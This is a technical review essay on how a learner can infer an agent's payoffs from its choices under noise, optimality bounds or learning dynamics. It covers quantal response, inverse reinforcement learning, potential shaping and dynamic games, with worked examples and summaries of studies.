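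If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating the patient has an expected loss of c(1 − q), and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. So treatment is the better choice when q is at least c. A doctor with c = 0.1 treats everyone whose chance of a heart attack is 10% or more, which means she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

This doctor makes the best possible decision every time, given what she knows. A learner who knows q for each patient can conclude that c lies between the highest q she left untreated and the lowest q she treated. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any estimate in this range is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

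ln(2/δ)/(p_c·ε)

decisions. Here p_c is roughly the density of cases near the doctor's threshold. If all values of q from 0 to 1 are equally common, p_c is 1, and a precision of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 370 decisions. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 3,700. They also prove that no method can do better in general, except by a constant factor.

If every case is clear, we can't infer c from the doctor's decisions, because she treats all the patients who are certainly having a heart attack and nobody else, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell give the similar example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, but people may disagree about one who has symptoms and no test result, depending on how they weigh public health against individual freedom.

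Their argument works for any visible quantity with a threshold, including a noisy agent's random offers if the learner could see them. The figures below come from applying the formulas to the gap of 0.37. The random offers follow the distribution for λ = 7.6, and the learner wants at least a 95% chance of an error below ε. When the learner chooses the payments, the agent has no noise.

| What the learner can do | Growth in choices needed | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
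|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the payments | log(1/ε) | 6 | 9 |
| See random payments, but not choose them | 1/ε | 940 | 9,100 |
| Neither | 1/ε² | 12,000 | 1,200,000 |

The agent makes the same choices in the last two rows. Seeing the payments cuts the number of choices needed by more than 90% at the lower precision and by more than 99% at the higher one.

The learner also has to know what the doctor believes. If the doctor overestimates the chance of a heart attack, she will treat patients whose true probability is below c, and the learner will conclude that she minds missed heart attacks more than she does. Laidlaw and Russell assume that both the doctor and the learner know the true probabilities, but acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. They also assume that the doctor minimises expected cost, which people don't always do.

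### Doctors who ignore information

Laidlaw and Russell model imperfect doctors in two ways, both without random errors. In each, the doctor picks the best decision rule from a limited set, such as the rules that use only blood pressure and heart rate. They find this more realistic than noise, because one wouldn't expect a doctor to randomly send home patients who are clearly having a heart attack.

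In one model, the learner knows which information the doctor uses. It can then calculate the probability of a heart attack from that information alone and look for the threshold as before. The formula for the number of decisions is the same, but p_c now measures the density of these new probabilities. The result requires that a higher c never leads the doctor to treat someone she would otherwise have left untreated.

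In the other model, the learner knows only that the doctor ignores something. It has to find a combination of the information she uses and c that fits her decisions, and several combinations may fit almost equally well. The number of decisions it needs grows with 1/ε², as it does for a noisy agent. Laidlaw and Russell also need a smoothness condition, and they give a case in which c can't be identified without it. If the doctor uses few pieces of information, the number of decisions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of pieces she could have used.

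If the learner knows only that the doctor's expected cost is within a small margin of the lowest possible, it can narrow the range of c but can't determine c exactly, even with unlimited data. For example, if the doctor treats everyone with a chance of at least 10%, c may be 0.1, or it may be 0.12 and she is applying a slightly wrong threshold. A learner that knows such margins for several agents can combine the resulting limits.

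### Imperfect agents beside an optimal one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that sees one optimal agent and several imperfect ones in the same planning problem. For example, a racing team might have records of professional drivers, test drivers and beginners. For each imperfect agent, the learner knows a bound ξ on how much less payoff it gets than the optimal agent.

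In the simplest example, the optimal agent takes action A₁, an imperfect agent takes A₂, and the two behave identically afterwards. The optimal agent's choice shows only that A₁'s reward is at least as high as A₂'s. With the bound, the imperfect agent's choice also shows that the difference is at most ξ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ξ is 0.2, this rules out 64% of the reward pairs that fit the optimal agent's choice.

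Neither agent has to behave randomly for this to work. The bound is cardinal information, and the imperfect agent's behaviour shows which actions it applies to. Poiani and colleagues show that, in general, if an imperfect agent takes an action that the optimal agent doesn't, there is a limit to how much worse that action can be. The limit is tighter the more often the imperfect agent takes the action. It is ξ if the agent always takes the action in some state, and 2ξ if it takes it half the time.

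An imperfect agent adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if ξ is so large that any behaviour would satisfy the bound. The most useful agents act very differently from the optimal agent but do almost as well. The learner also needs data on the imperfect agents, and in the worst case much more if they rarely take some of their actions.

### Doing without an optimal agent

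*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require an optimal agent. The learner sees several imperfect demonstrators and knows, for each one, a bound ξ on how much less it earns than the best possible behaviour. The feasible set contains every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 across all state-action pairs, which fixes their scale.

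A new demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. It shrinks the set exactly when its ξ is smaller than the largest shortfall it would have under any reward function still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check, though a demonstrator can shrink the set without meeting it:

ξ < α/n

Here n is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the (discounted) share of its time that the new demonstrator spends elsewhere. To see why this is enough, suppose the reward is 1/n for every visited pair and 0 for the rest. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward function, so it is in the set. The new demonstrator falls short of optimal by α/n, so a smaller bound rules the reward function out. If the earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, its bound has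 to be below 0.004. The threshold is small because the rewards add up to 1.

Two theorems describe when the set comes close to the rewards that make the truly optimal behaviour optimal. Kim and colleagues measure the mismatch by the optimal behaviour's largest shortfall under any reward function in the set.

One theorem requires demonstrators that are close to optimal, at least in combination. For any weighted mixture of the demonstrators, the mismatch is at most the mixture's average ξ plus its distance from the optimal behaviour. That distance is the sum of the differences between how much time the mixture and the optimal behaviour spend on each state–action pair.

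The other theorem requires enough variety instead. Take any wrong reward function, under which the optimal behaviour falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires a correct reward function and a demonstrator for which two things are true:

- Under the correct function, the demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of its bound.
- Moving from the correct function to the wrong one increases the optimal behaviour's lead over the demonstrator.

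The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong function is then the sum of three parts: its original shortfall of at least ξ − δ, the increase in the optimal behaviour's lead, and the optimal behaviour's own shortfall of more than δ. The sum is more than ξ, so the bound rules out the wrong function. If this holds for every wrong function, the mismatch is at most δ.

The variety condition is hard to meet. Suppose a job has two equally important tasks, and each can be done in a right or a wrong way. One worker always gets the first task right and the second wrong, and another does the reverse. If both have the same bound, the learner can't tell which way is right, even though one of the workers does each task correctly, because each worker's shortfall would be the same if the labels "right" and "wrong" were swapped for both tasks.

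Even a mismatch of zero doesn't identify the rewards, because a reward function that is the same everywhere satisfies any bound. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward function in the set that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a deliberately weak baseline, such as random behaviour.

### Comparison with methods that model the noise

Kim and colleagues compare their approach with two other methods. The first is a maximum-entropy method, which assumes that every demonstrator gives a quantal response, sets each demonstrator's λ in advance from that demonstrator's bound, and looks for the rewards that best explain all the data together. The second is a ranking method, which fits the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between demonstrators. Kim and colleagues prove that both methods can be wrong by a constant amount even where the closeness theorem guarantees an arbitrarily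 small mismatch for the feasible set.

Their example for the maximum-entropy method has a right action and a wrong one. Suppose one demonstrator takes the right action 99% of the time, and three others always take the wrong one. About 75% of the observed choices are then wrong, so a learner that assumes the same λ for everyone will infer that the wrong action is better. The feasible-set method gives the three other demonstrators a bound of 1, which rules out nothing. If the good demonstrator has a bound of 0.01, the wrong action can be better by at most about 0.01.

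This failure comes from the noise model, not from learning from noise. A quantal-response agent never takes the worse action more often than the better one, so the three bad demonstrators violate the method's main assumption. The example for the ranking method is less fair, because its comparisons never include the best action against a mediocre one, whereas the feasible-set method receives a bound of zero for a demonstrator who always takes the best action.

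Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts to the goal. Demonstrators ignored any portals they didn't know about. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the behaviour that is optimal under the estimated rewards falls short, averaged over 20 random maps (lower is better).

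| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. They then measured how often the model preferred an optimal answer to one with at most one error. With the feasible-set method, this rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

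These results show that a learner can get useful rewards from demonstrators who are each bad at most of the task. But the demonstrators' errors were systematic by design, which suits a method that doesn't assume quantal errors. In the grid, all the demonstrators had the same bound of 0.1, although some were far more skilled than others, so the experiment didn't test the theorems under their exact conditions. The rule for choosing one reward function from the set may also explain part of the success.

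Someone has to supply the bounds, but without knowing the payoffs, it is hard to say how much payoff a demonstrator loses. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up. The bounds play much the same role as λ under quantal response, since both link behaviour to the size of payoffs and the learner must get both from elsewhere.

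### Agents that are still learning

An agent's behaviour also varies while it is learning what works. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, use this variation to estimate how much advertisers value a click on their adverts in Microsoft's search results. They assume only that an advertiser has low regret, meaning that it does almost as well over time as it would have with the best single bid.

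Each bid the advertiser could have made then limits what its value per click could be. Suppose a higher bid would have brought 10 more clicks and cost $12 more, while a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved $6. An advertiser with no regret must value a click between $0.60 and $1.20. If its total regret could be as high as $2, the range widens to $0.40–$1.40.

In Microsoft's data, advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% less than their estimated values. Nobody knew the true values, so this doesn't show that the estimates were right. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, found that methods based on low regret predicted advertisers' bids on Bing better than methods that assume constant best responses. This supports the assumption that advertisers have low regret, but is only indirect evidence that the estimated values are accurate.

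Payments are less effective with agents of this kind. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, explain that the halving search can fail because past payments also affect what the agent does now. An agent that has done much better than any fixed action would have can ignore new offers for many rounds and still have low regret. Their method repeatedly lowers the payment for whichever action the agent takes, relative to the payments for the other actions. Over time, the average payments cancel out the payoff differences between the actions, so the learner can infer those differences from the payments. This takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and they prove that no method can improve on this dependence on ε if low regret is all the learner can assume.

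A learner that knows more about how the agent explores can infer what the agent currently believes. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) uses the example of watching a friend try out slot machines. If the friend picks machines at random but favours those that seem to pay more, the choice probabilities reveal how large the friend thinks the differences in payout are. Once the friend settles on one machine, very different beliefs lead to almost the same choices.

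The friend's beliefs may also be wrong. Petriconi and colleagues cite a lower bound by Guo and colleagues on the error in estimating the true payoffs. An efficient agent tries each bad machine so rarely that the learner's error may shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would then reduce the error by only about 30%.

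### Where the learner still needs noise

The learner needs noise when an agent faces the same choice repeatedly and the learner can neither change the stakes nor see them change. The learner also needs noise when the stakes vary but never enough to make the agent switch, as with the dominated action in Wu and colleagues' game.

If the stakes do cross the switching point, choices near indifference are enough to identify the payoff gap, and a rational agent's choices usually reveal it faster than a noisy agent's. The doctor's borderline patients and well-chosen payments both provide such choices. Bounds on how far demonstrators fall short of optimal can limit payoff gaps without noise or indifference, but only because these bounds already contain information about the size of payoffs.

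Noise can still help a learner find the point where the follower switches actions, which can take exponentially many queries if the follower is rational. At λ = 7.6, a noisy follower takes the worse action at least 5% of the time when the payoff gap between the two actions is below about 0.39, so the learner can estimate how far away the switching point is without crossing it.

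## What stays hidden even when the noise model is right?

A learner that knows an agent's choices follow the quantal response formula exactly, and has seen enough of them to know every choice probability, may still be unable to recover all the payoffs. The smallest ambiguity is a constant that can be added to every payoff on a menu without changing the choice probabilities. The overall scale of the payoffs can also stay hidden. Much more stays hidden in games and planning problems, because each choice probability depends on several payoffs at once.

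### The scale of the payoffs

Quantal response depends only on λ times each payoff, so a careful agent playing for small stakes can behave exactly like a careless one playing for large stakes.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) ask what a learner must know to recover both the payoffs and λ. They study two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that both players have the same λ and that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. In a game between a burglar and a guard, for example, the features might be the cash and the jewellery in each room, and the learner would only have to find the weight on each.

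To fix the scale, the Blind-IGT method requires the learner to know the length of the weight vector, i.e. the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It counts how often each player takes each action, then uses least squares to estimate λ times each weight. Suppose the estimates are 1.2 and 1.6, which form a vector of length 2. If the true weight vector has length 1, then λ must be 2 and the weights must be 0.6 and 0.8.

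Virk and colleagues prove that the answer is unique exactly when two conditions hold:

- **Rank:** the players' behaviour provides as many independent equations as there are weights.
- **Non-uniformity:** the players do not choose all their actions equally often.

Rock–paper–scissors fails both conditions. The players choose each action a third of the time whatever the stakes and whatever λ is, so their behaviour carries no information about either. (The rank condition actually implies the other one here. If the equations are independent and the weights are not all zero, at least one action must be more common than another.)

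When the conditions hold, the errors in the weights and in λ shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observed rounds. This rate also requires every action to have at least some minimum probability.

Virk and colleagues compared Blind-IGT with a standard method that takes λ as given. They used simulated games with ten actions on each side, 10,000 rounds, a true λ of 0.5 and true weights of length 1.

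| Method | What the learner assumes | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-IGT | Length = 1 (correct) | 0.12 |
| Standard | λ = 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Standard | λ = 1 | 0.50 |
| Standard | λ = 0.25 | 1.04 |

The last two errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming λ is twice its true value halves every weight, which gives an error of 0.5, and assuming it is half its true value doubles every weight, which gives an error of 1. Virk and colleagues stress that Blind-IGT needs no prior knowledge of λ, but it was given the exact length of the weights. The comparison shows only that a learner can use one of these facts in place of the other.

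If the learner assumes the wrong length, all the weights are wrong by the same factor and the estimate of λ is wrong by the inverse of that factor, but the ratios between the weights remain correct. Virk and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the assumed length ranged from a tenth of the true length to ten times it.

The ratios are enough for many purposes. They determine which action is best for the agent and how it would trade one feature against another. The learner can also predict the agent's choices from λ times the payoffs alone, as long as λ doesn't change.

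The scale matters when the learner wants to compare or add up the payoffs of different agents. Suppose Ana and Ben are having lunch together. When they eat alone, Ana picks the noodle bar over the pizzeria 88% of the time, while Ben picks the pizzeria 73% of the time. The payoff gap times λ is therefore 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. If both have a λ of 1, the noodle bar gives them the higher total payoff. But if Ana's λ is 4 and Ben's is still 1, her gap is 0.5 and the pizzeria is better. Rescaling both people's payoffs to the same length would make the restaurants tie, but only because the learner assumes that Ana and Ben care equally. The learner could use payments to measure both gaps in money, though a dollar may be worth more to one of them.

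### One equilibrium of a simultaneous-move game

Even a learner who knows λ can be missing most of the payoffs in a game. In a zero-sum game where the row player has m actions and the column player has n, let Q(a, b) be the row player's payoff, and let μ(a) and ν(b) be the frequencies with which the two players choose each action. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), comparing each row with row 1 gives

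Σ_b ν(b)·(Q(a, b) − Q(1, b)) = ln(μ(a)/μ(1))/λ

and comparing each column with column 1 gives

Σ_a μ(a)·(Q(a, b) − Q(a, 1)) = −ln(ν(b)/ν(1))/λ

That makes m + n − 2 equations for mn unknown payoffs. A 3×3 game has four equations and nine unknowns, which leaves five numbers free. One is the additive constant. The other four describe the strategic interaction, meaning how each player's payoff gaps depend on what the opponent does.

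Suppose λ is 1, the row player chooses Top half the time and Middle and Bottom a quarter of the time each, and the column player divides its choices between Left, Centre and Right in the same way. Here are two payoff tables for the row player that both produce this behaviour:

| | Independent game: Left | Centre | Right | Matching game: Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
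| Middle | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | −1.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | −1.69 | 1 | 1 |

In the independent game, Top is better than the other rows by 0.69 whatever the column player does. In the matching game, Top is much better against Left and worse against Centre or Right. If the column player started choosing Left every time, the row player would still choose Top 50% of the time in the independent game, but would choose it 88% of the time in the matching game.

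A learner can build an independent game like this from any QRE by setting Q(a, b) = (ln μ(a) − ln ν(b))/λ. So unless the learner knows something else about the payoffs, it can't tell from a single equilibrium whether either player's incentives depend on the other's actions. A leader in a Stackelberg game can get the missing equations by varying its commitments, but in a simultaneous-move game the learner sees each player respond to only one strategy of the other.

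Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, reduce the number of unknowns by writing payoffs as weighted sums of known features, the same assumption that Virk and colleagues make. With d features and a known λ, they prove that the weights are unique exactly when the m + n − 2 equations have rank d, meaning that d of them are independent. This is impossible if d is larger than m + n − 2. The squared error in the payoff table, summed over all entries, is then at most of order

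(m² + n² + (m + n)·log(1/δ))/N

with probability at least 1 − δ. The error itself therefore shrinks with 1/√N, and larger games take more data.

In simulated games with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, the estimated weights and payoffs for a 4×6 game with two features converged to the true ones at about the predicted rate. In a 6×6 game with six features, the estimated weights did not converge to the true weights, although the equilibrium calculated from them did converge to the true equilibrium. The 6×6 game had ten equations for six unknowns, so having enough equations doesn't guarantee that enough of them are independent.

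When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of feasible weights below a given length. They prove that this estimate converges to the true set, also at a rate of 1/√N.

Liao and colleagues also ran games with several steps, in which the players' actions change the state. As the sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000, the error in the predicted strategies fell by 66%, close to what the 1/√N rate implies, but the error in the rewards fell by only 41%. They treat the accuracy of the predicted strategies as the most important measure, because it shows whether the recovered payoffs explain the observed behaviour. This is a weak test of the payoffs, since both of the 3×3 tables above would pass it perfectly. They also propose using the recovered payoffs to simulate alternative market scenarios, among other uses, and the learner needs the right table for that.

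### Payoff sets under Nash play

Barbara and colleagues make no assumption about the form of the noise, and look for every payoff table under which the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium. If both players in a zero-sum game use all their actions, this gives the same equations as a QRE but with zeros on the right-hand side, because perfectly rational players only mix between equally good actions. The number of free payoffs is therefore the same. In this case, quantal response adds only the size of the average payoff gaps, which rules out the all-zero table and, if λ is known, fixes the scale.

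If a player never uses an action, Nash play gives only an inequality for it, which makes the feasible set hard to estimate. In the two-row game described earlier, a player who always picks the second row shows only that it is at least as good as the first. But if the player picks the first row even once in a billion rounds, the two rows must be exactly equally good. No realistic amount of data can distinguish the two cases, although their feasible sets are very different. Barbara and colleagues prove that, because of such cases, no fixed number of observations is enough to learn the feasible set in every game.

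The problem becomes manageable if every action that a player uses has at least some minimum probability π. With n actions per player, the number of observations for a precision of ε then has to be of order

log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ))/ε²

The left-hand term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use. If π is 1%, about 300 observations give a 95% chance of seeing a particular action at least once. The rest is the number needed to estimate the frequencies. Barbara and colleagues show that a simple method achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. It counts the actions and returns every payoff table for which the observed frequencies are an equilibrium.

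Players may also be only approximately rational, each losing at most α compared with its best response. Like the bounds on imperfect demonstrators, this assumption limits payoff gaps without a noise model. If a player takes the worse of two actions with probability π, the gap between them is at most α/π. With α = 0.02 and π = 5%, the gap is at most 0.4, whereas quantal response with λ = 7.6 would give a single value, 0.39.

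Approximate play also removes the sudden jump in the feasible set, because an action with a tiny probability can now have almost any payoff gap. When ε is small, the learner needs on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²·α) observations. A tighter bound on the players' losses rules out more payoffs, but in the worst case a bound ten times tighter requires ten times as much data.

### Potential shaping in planning problems

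A planning agent cares about its immediate reward and about where its action leads. A learner who sees only the agent's choices can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from each.

Suppose someone is either at home or in a hotel and decides each day whether to stay or move. They discount future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.9 per day. Add a refundable deposit to their rewards, so that moving to the hotel costs an extra 9, each further day there earns 1 in interest, and going home returns 10.

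| Action | Original reward | Reward with deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 1 | 1 |
| Move to the hotel | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in the hotel | 2 | 3 |
| Go home | 0 | 10 |

The deposit makes being in the hotel worth exactly 10 more. A person who moves there from home pays 9 today and has 10 more tomorrow, which is worth 9 today, so the deposit doesn't change the value of moving. In the hotel, going home returns 10 immediately, while staying earns 1 and keeps a deposit worth 9 today. Both actions gain 10, so the gap between them stays the same. Since quantal response depends only on gaps in long-run value, the deposit doesn't change a noisy agent's behaviour, just as it doesn't change a perfect planner's. If λ = 1 and the person counts entropy as part of their payoff, they move to the hotel on 59% of days that start at home and stay on 97% of days that start in the hotel, with or without the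 deposit.

This is an example of potential shaping. In general, one can choose any number h(s) for each state s, called its potential, and add

h(s) − γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·h(s′)

to the reward for action a. The value of each state rises by h(s), and the choices stay the same. In the example, the potential is 0 at home and 10 in the hotel.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that nothing else stays hidden in this setting. If a learner knows λ, γ, the effects of each action and all the choice probabilities π(a|s), it can pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function then fits:

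r(s, a) = ln π(a|s)/λ + v(s) − γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

One can check this by counting. With S states and A actions, there are S·A rewards but only S·(A − 1) independent choice frequencies, which leaves one unknown per state. The hotel example has four rewards and two frequencies, so two numbers stay hidden, the familiar constant and the size of the deposit.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward function under which the agent looks completely short-sighted, because every state has the same value, so only the immediate reward matters. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume this. Using such a method, we would conclude that the person likes the trip to the hotel for its own sake, when they may dislike the trip and like being there.

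The distinction matters when circumstances change, because a learner who picked the wrong reward function would predict the new behaviour badly despite having predicted the old behaviour perfectly. Suppose the trip to the hotel now fails half the time and leaves the person at home. Under the original rewards, they would attempt it on 53% of the days they start at home. Under the rewards with the deposit, they would attempt it on only 15% of those days, because they would pay 9 for every attempt, including the failed ones.

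### Adding a second environment or discount factor

One possible remedy is to observe the person in both situations. The deposit is neutral only if its price matches the chance of reaching the hotel, so two reward functions that predict the same choices when the trip always succeeds will predict different choices when it often fails. In this example, the two sets of choice frequencies determine all four rewards up to a constant.

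Observing someone with the same rewards but a different discount factor would also reveal whether there was a deposit. If their γ were 0.5, a deposit would mean paying 9 today for 10 tomorrow, which is worth only 5 to them today, so they would choose the hotel less often than they would without one.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough if they differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states their condition in terms of potentials: adding a constant must be the only change to the rewards that is a potential shaping in both environments.

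This condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces it to computing the rank of a matrix. The matrix has 2S columns and describes how potentials in each environment would change the rewards. If two experts have the same rewards, their behaviour identifies those rewards up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2S − 1. The test extends to any number of experts. If two experts differ only in their discount factors, it reduces to checking whether the available actions lead to sufficiently different next states.

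These results assume that the experts have identical rewards and that λ is known. These assumptions are more plausible for one person in two situations than for two people with different amounts of patience. Prior knowledge about the rewards can also reduce the variation a learner needs. If the rewards depend only on the state, for example, a single expert can be enough, under the same condition as for two discount factors.

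Some rewards stay hidden however many experts the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that changes over time but that nothing in the problem, including the agent, can influence. If someone gets an extra 5 on every sunny day whatever they do, the bonus never affects their choices, so the learner can't detect it. Missing it is harmless as long as the weather stays outside their control, but the learner couldn't predict how much they would pay to move somewhere sunnier.

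A learner does not always need to know the true rewards. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward function that fits the behaviour of two experts will also produce optimal behaviour in a third environment.

They also warn that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small errors. A learner must normally estimate the effects of each action from data, and tiny errors can make two identical environments look different enough to pass the test. They provide an adjusted condition for this case.

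### When rivals also affect the payoffs

A firm that decides every quarter whether to serve a market faces both problems at once. Its choice affects its future position, as in a planning problem, and its profit depends on what its rivals do, as in a game. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out what a learner must observe to recover such a firm's payoffs if the learner already knows how the firm errs and how much it discounts the future.

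Suppose the firm earns 4 if its rival stays out and loses 2 if the rival enters. If the rival enters half the time, the firm expects to earn 1, the same as if it always earned 1 whatever the rival did. The learner can separate these cases by observing the firm when the rival enters more or less often. But this doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, which depends on how actions change the state. To remove that, the learner needs a second environment where actions affect the state differently. Liu and Lin prove that neither kind of variation can replace the other if the payoffs can take any form.

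The smallest case has two states, two actions for the firm and two for the rival, which gives eight payoffs, or seven up to a constant. The learner needs three rival policies and two environments to recover them. Two rival policies are enough to recover the payoff differences between the firm's own actions. The third is needed to recover the payoffs that the firm gets in a given state whatever it does, because these affect its choices only through the states it expects to reach later.

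With M states and B possible combinations of rival actions, the learner needs at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) rival policies, rounded up. B doubles with each additional rival that can either enter or stay out. With five such rivals and at least 32 states, the learner would need 33 policies. If it knows that the rivals' effects add up, it needs only seven. One environment can then also be enough, though the learner may need more rival policies.

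### Identified but barely measured

These counts hold even if the rival policies are almost identical. With unlimited data, the learner could recover every payoff from three policies in which the rival enters 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time.

With limited data, it has little chance. Suppose the rival's entry lowers the firm's payoff gap between two actions by 1, and the firm has λ = 1 and chooses each action about half the time. Moving the rival's entry rate from 50.0% to 50.1% changes the average gap by only 0.001. To measure this change with a standard error of half its size, the learner would need about 32 million choices under each policy. If the entry rate moved from 25% to 75% instead, 128 choices under each would do. (This ignores any effects on future states.)

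Liu and Lin prove a general version of this. If all the observed rival policies lie within a distance η of a common centre, the signal about the hardest payoffs to measure is at most proportional to η, so ten times less variation means about a hundred times as much data is needed. The problem is worse for payoffs that depend on two rivals jointly, such as an extra loss when both enter. Rivals who choose independently reveal such a payoff only when both change their behaviour, so the signal is proportional to η², and ten times less variation means 10,000 times as much data is needed. Adding more environments, or more rival policies within the same narrow range, doesn't change these rates.

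In simulations with 2,000 markets and one rival, the confidence interval for a payoff that depended on the rival shrank from 8.77 to 0.30 as η increased from 0.02 to 0.4. The interval for a payoff that didn't depend on the rival stayed at about 0.11. Ordinary confidence intervals can also be misleading because they ignore errors in the learner's estimate of the rivals' behaviour. In a design with two rivals and 8,000 markets, nominal 95% intervals for one kind of payoff contained the true value only 75% of the time. Liu and Lin use a different type of interval that accounts for these errors.

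Liu and Lin then applied their method to American Airlines' decisions about which routes to fly between 2016 and 2019, with Southwest as the rival. The data cover 241 routes and 2,204 route-quarter combinations. Southwest was active in 95.4% of these, so there was little variation to learn from. Liu and Lin divided the data into six groups by period and distance to look for differences in Southwest's behaviour. In three of the five divisions they tried, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

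The main analysis had 48 unknown payoff parameters, and its equations had rank 42. Apart from the constant, there are five combinations of payoffs that the data can't determine at all. The others are identified in principle, but even the best-measured combination involving Southwest had a 95% interval 52.7 logit units wide. A logit unit is one unit of log-odds, or of λ times payoff. American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 logit units, and narrowing the interval to that width would take roughly 35 times as much information. With a finer division into 60 states, more than half of the cells contained no observations, yet the rank test still classified most of the payoffs as identified.

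Liu and Lin present this as a check on the data rather than an estimate of Southwest's effect on American. The six groups also differed in fuel prices and routes, so American's payoffs may not have been the same in all of them. The usable variation was therefore probably smaller than it looked. The data were also consistent with a model in which American's payoffs did not depend on Southwest.

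## What can be inferred if the form of the noise is unknown or wrong?

A learner can infer a payoff gap from an error rate only if it knows how the errors arise, which in practice it rarely does. With no assumptions about the noise, it can't even tell from choice frequencies which of two options the agent prefers. Fairly weak assumptions are enough to recover the ranking, but estimating the sizes of the gaps requires much stronger ones.

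### Choice frequencies alone

Suppose an agent chooses A over B 70% of the time. A looks better to it by 1 on those occasions, and B looks better by 4 on the other 30%. A's average perceived advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so if the agent's errors average out to zero, B is really better by 0.5. If B looked better by only 1 when the agent chose it, the agent would make the same choices, but A would really be better by 0.4.

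Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) prove in *Time Will Tell* that if errors average zero but can otherwise have any distribution, choice frequencies never reveal a preference between two options. They write that specialists already knew this but rarely said so.

If errors are symmetric, the agent chooses the better option more often, so the frequency of her choices reveals which option she prefers. But errors can be skewed for ordinary reasons. In one example from the literature, a person chooses between a safe $1 and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. Her utility from x dollars is x^α, where α measures her appetite for risk and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. She takes the lottery only when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. But on those occasions the lottery's utility can be much higher than the dollar's, so its average utility is higher by about 0.05.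 An analyst who assumed symmetric errors would wrongly conclude that she prefers the dollar.

The example's conclusion depends on measuring utility on a scale where $1 is always worth 1. If $20 were always worth 1 instead, she would make the same choices, but the safe dollar would have the higher average utility, 0.096 versus 0.05. When a person's tastes vary, their average preference can depend on how we compare one day's utility with another's.

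### Adding response times

People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a larger perceived gap always leads to a faster choice, without assuming how much faster. In the example with A and B, the agent would choose A slowly and B quickly, because B looks better by 4. Fast choices of the less popular option therefore suggest that the errors may be skewed.

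Let p be the frequency with which the agent chooses A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of its A and B choices that take no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A's payoff is at least as high as B's if, for every t,

p·F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p)·F_B(t)

In words, for any time limit, the agent chooses A within the limit at least as often as B. This is enough because each time limit corresponds to some gap size v, and the agent decides within the limit only if the perceived gap is at least v in one direction or the other. So for every v, A looks better by v or more at least as often as B does. The average perceived gap is the difference between these two probabilities, summed over all v, so it can't be negative.

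If neither option passes the test, the learner can't draw a conclusion. This would happen with the lottery, because the fastest choices favour the lottery while most choices favour the dollar.

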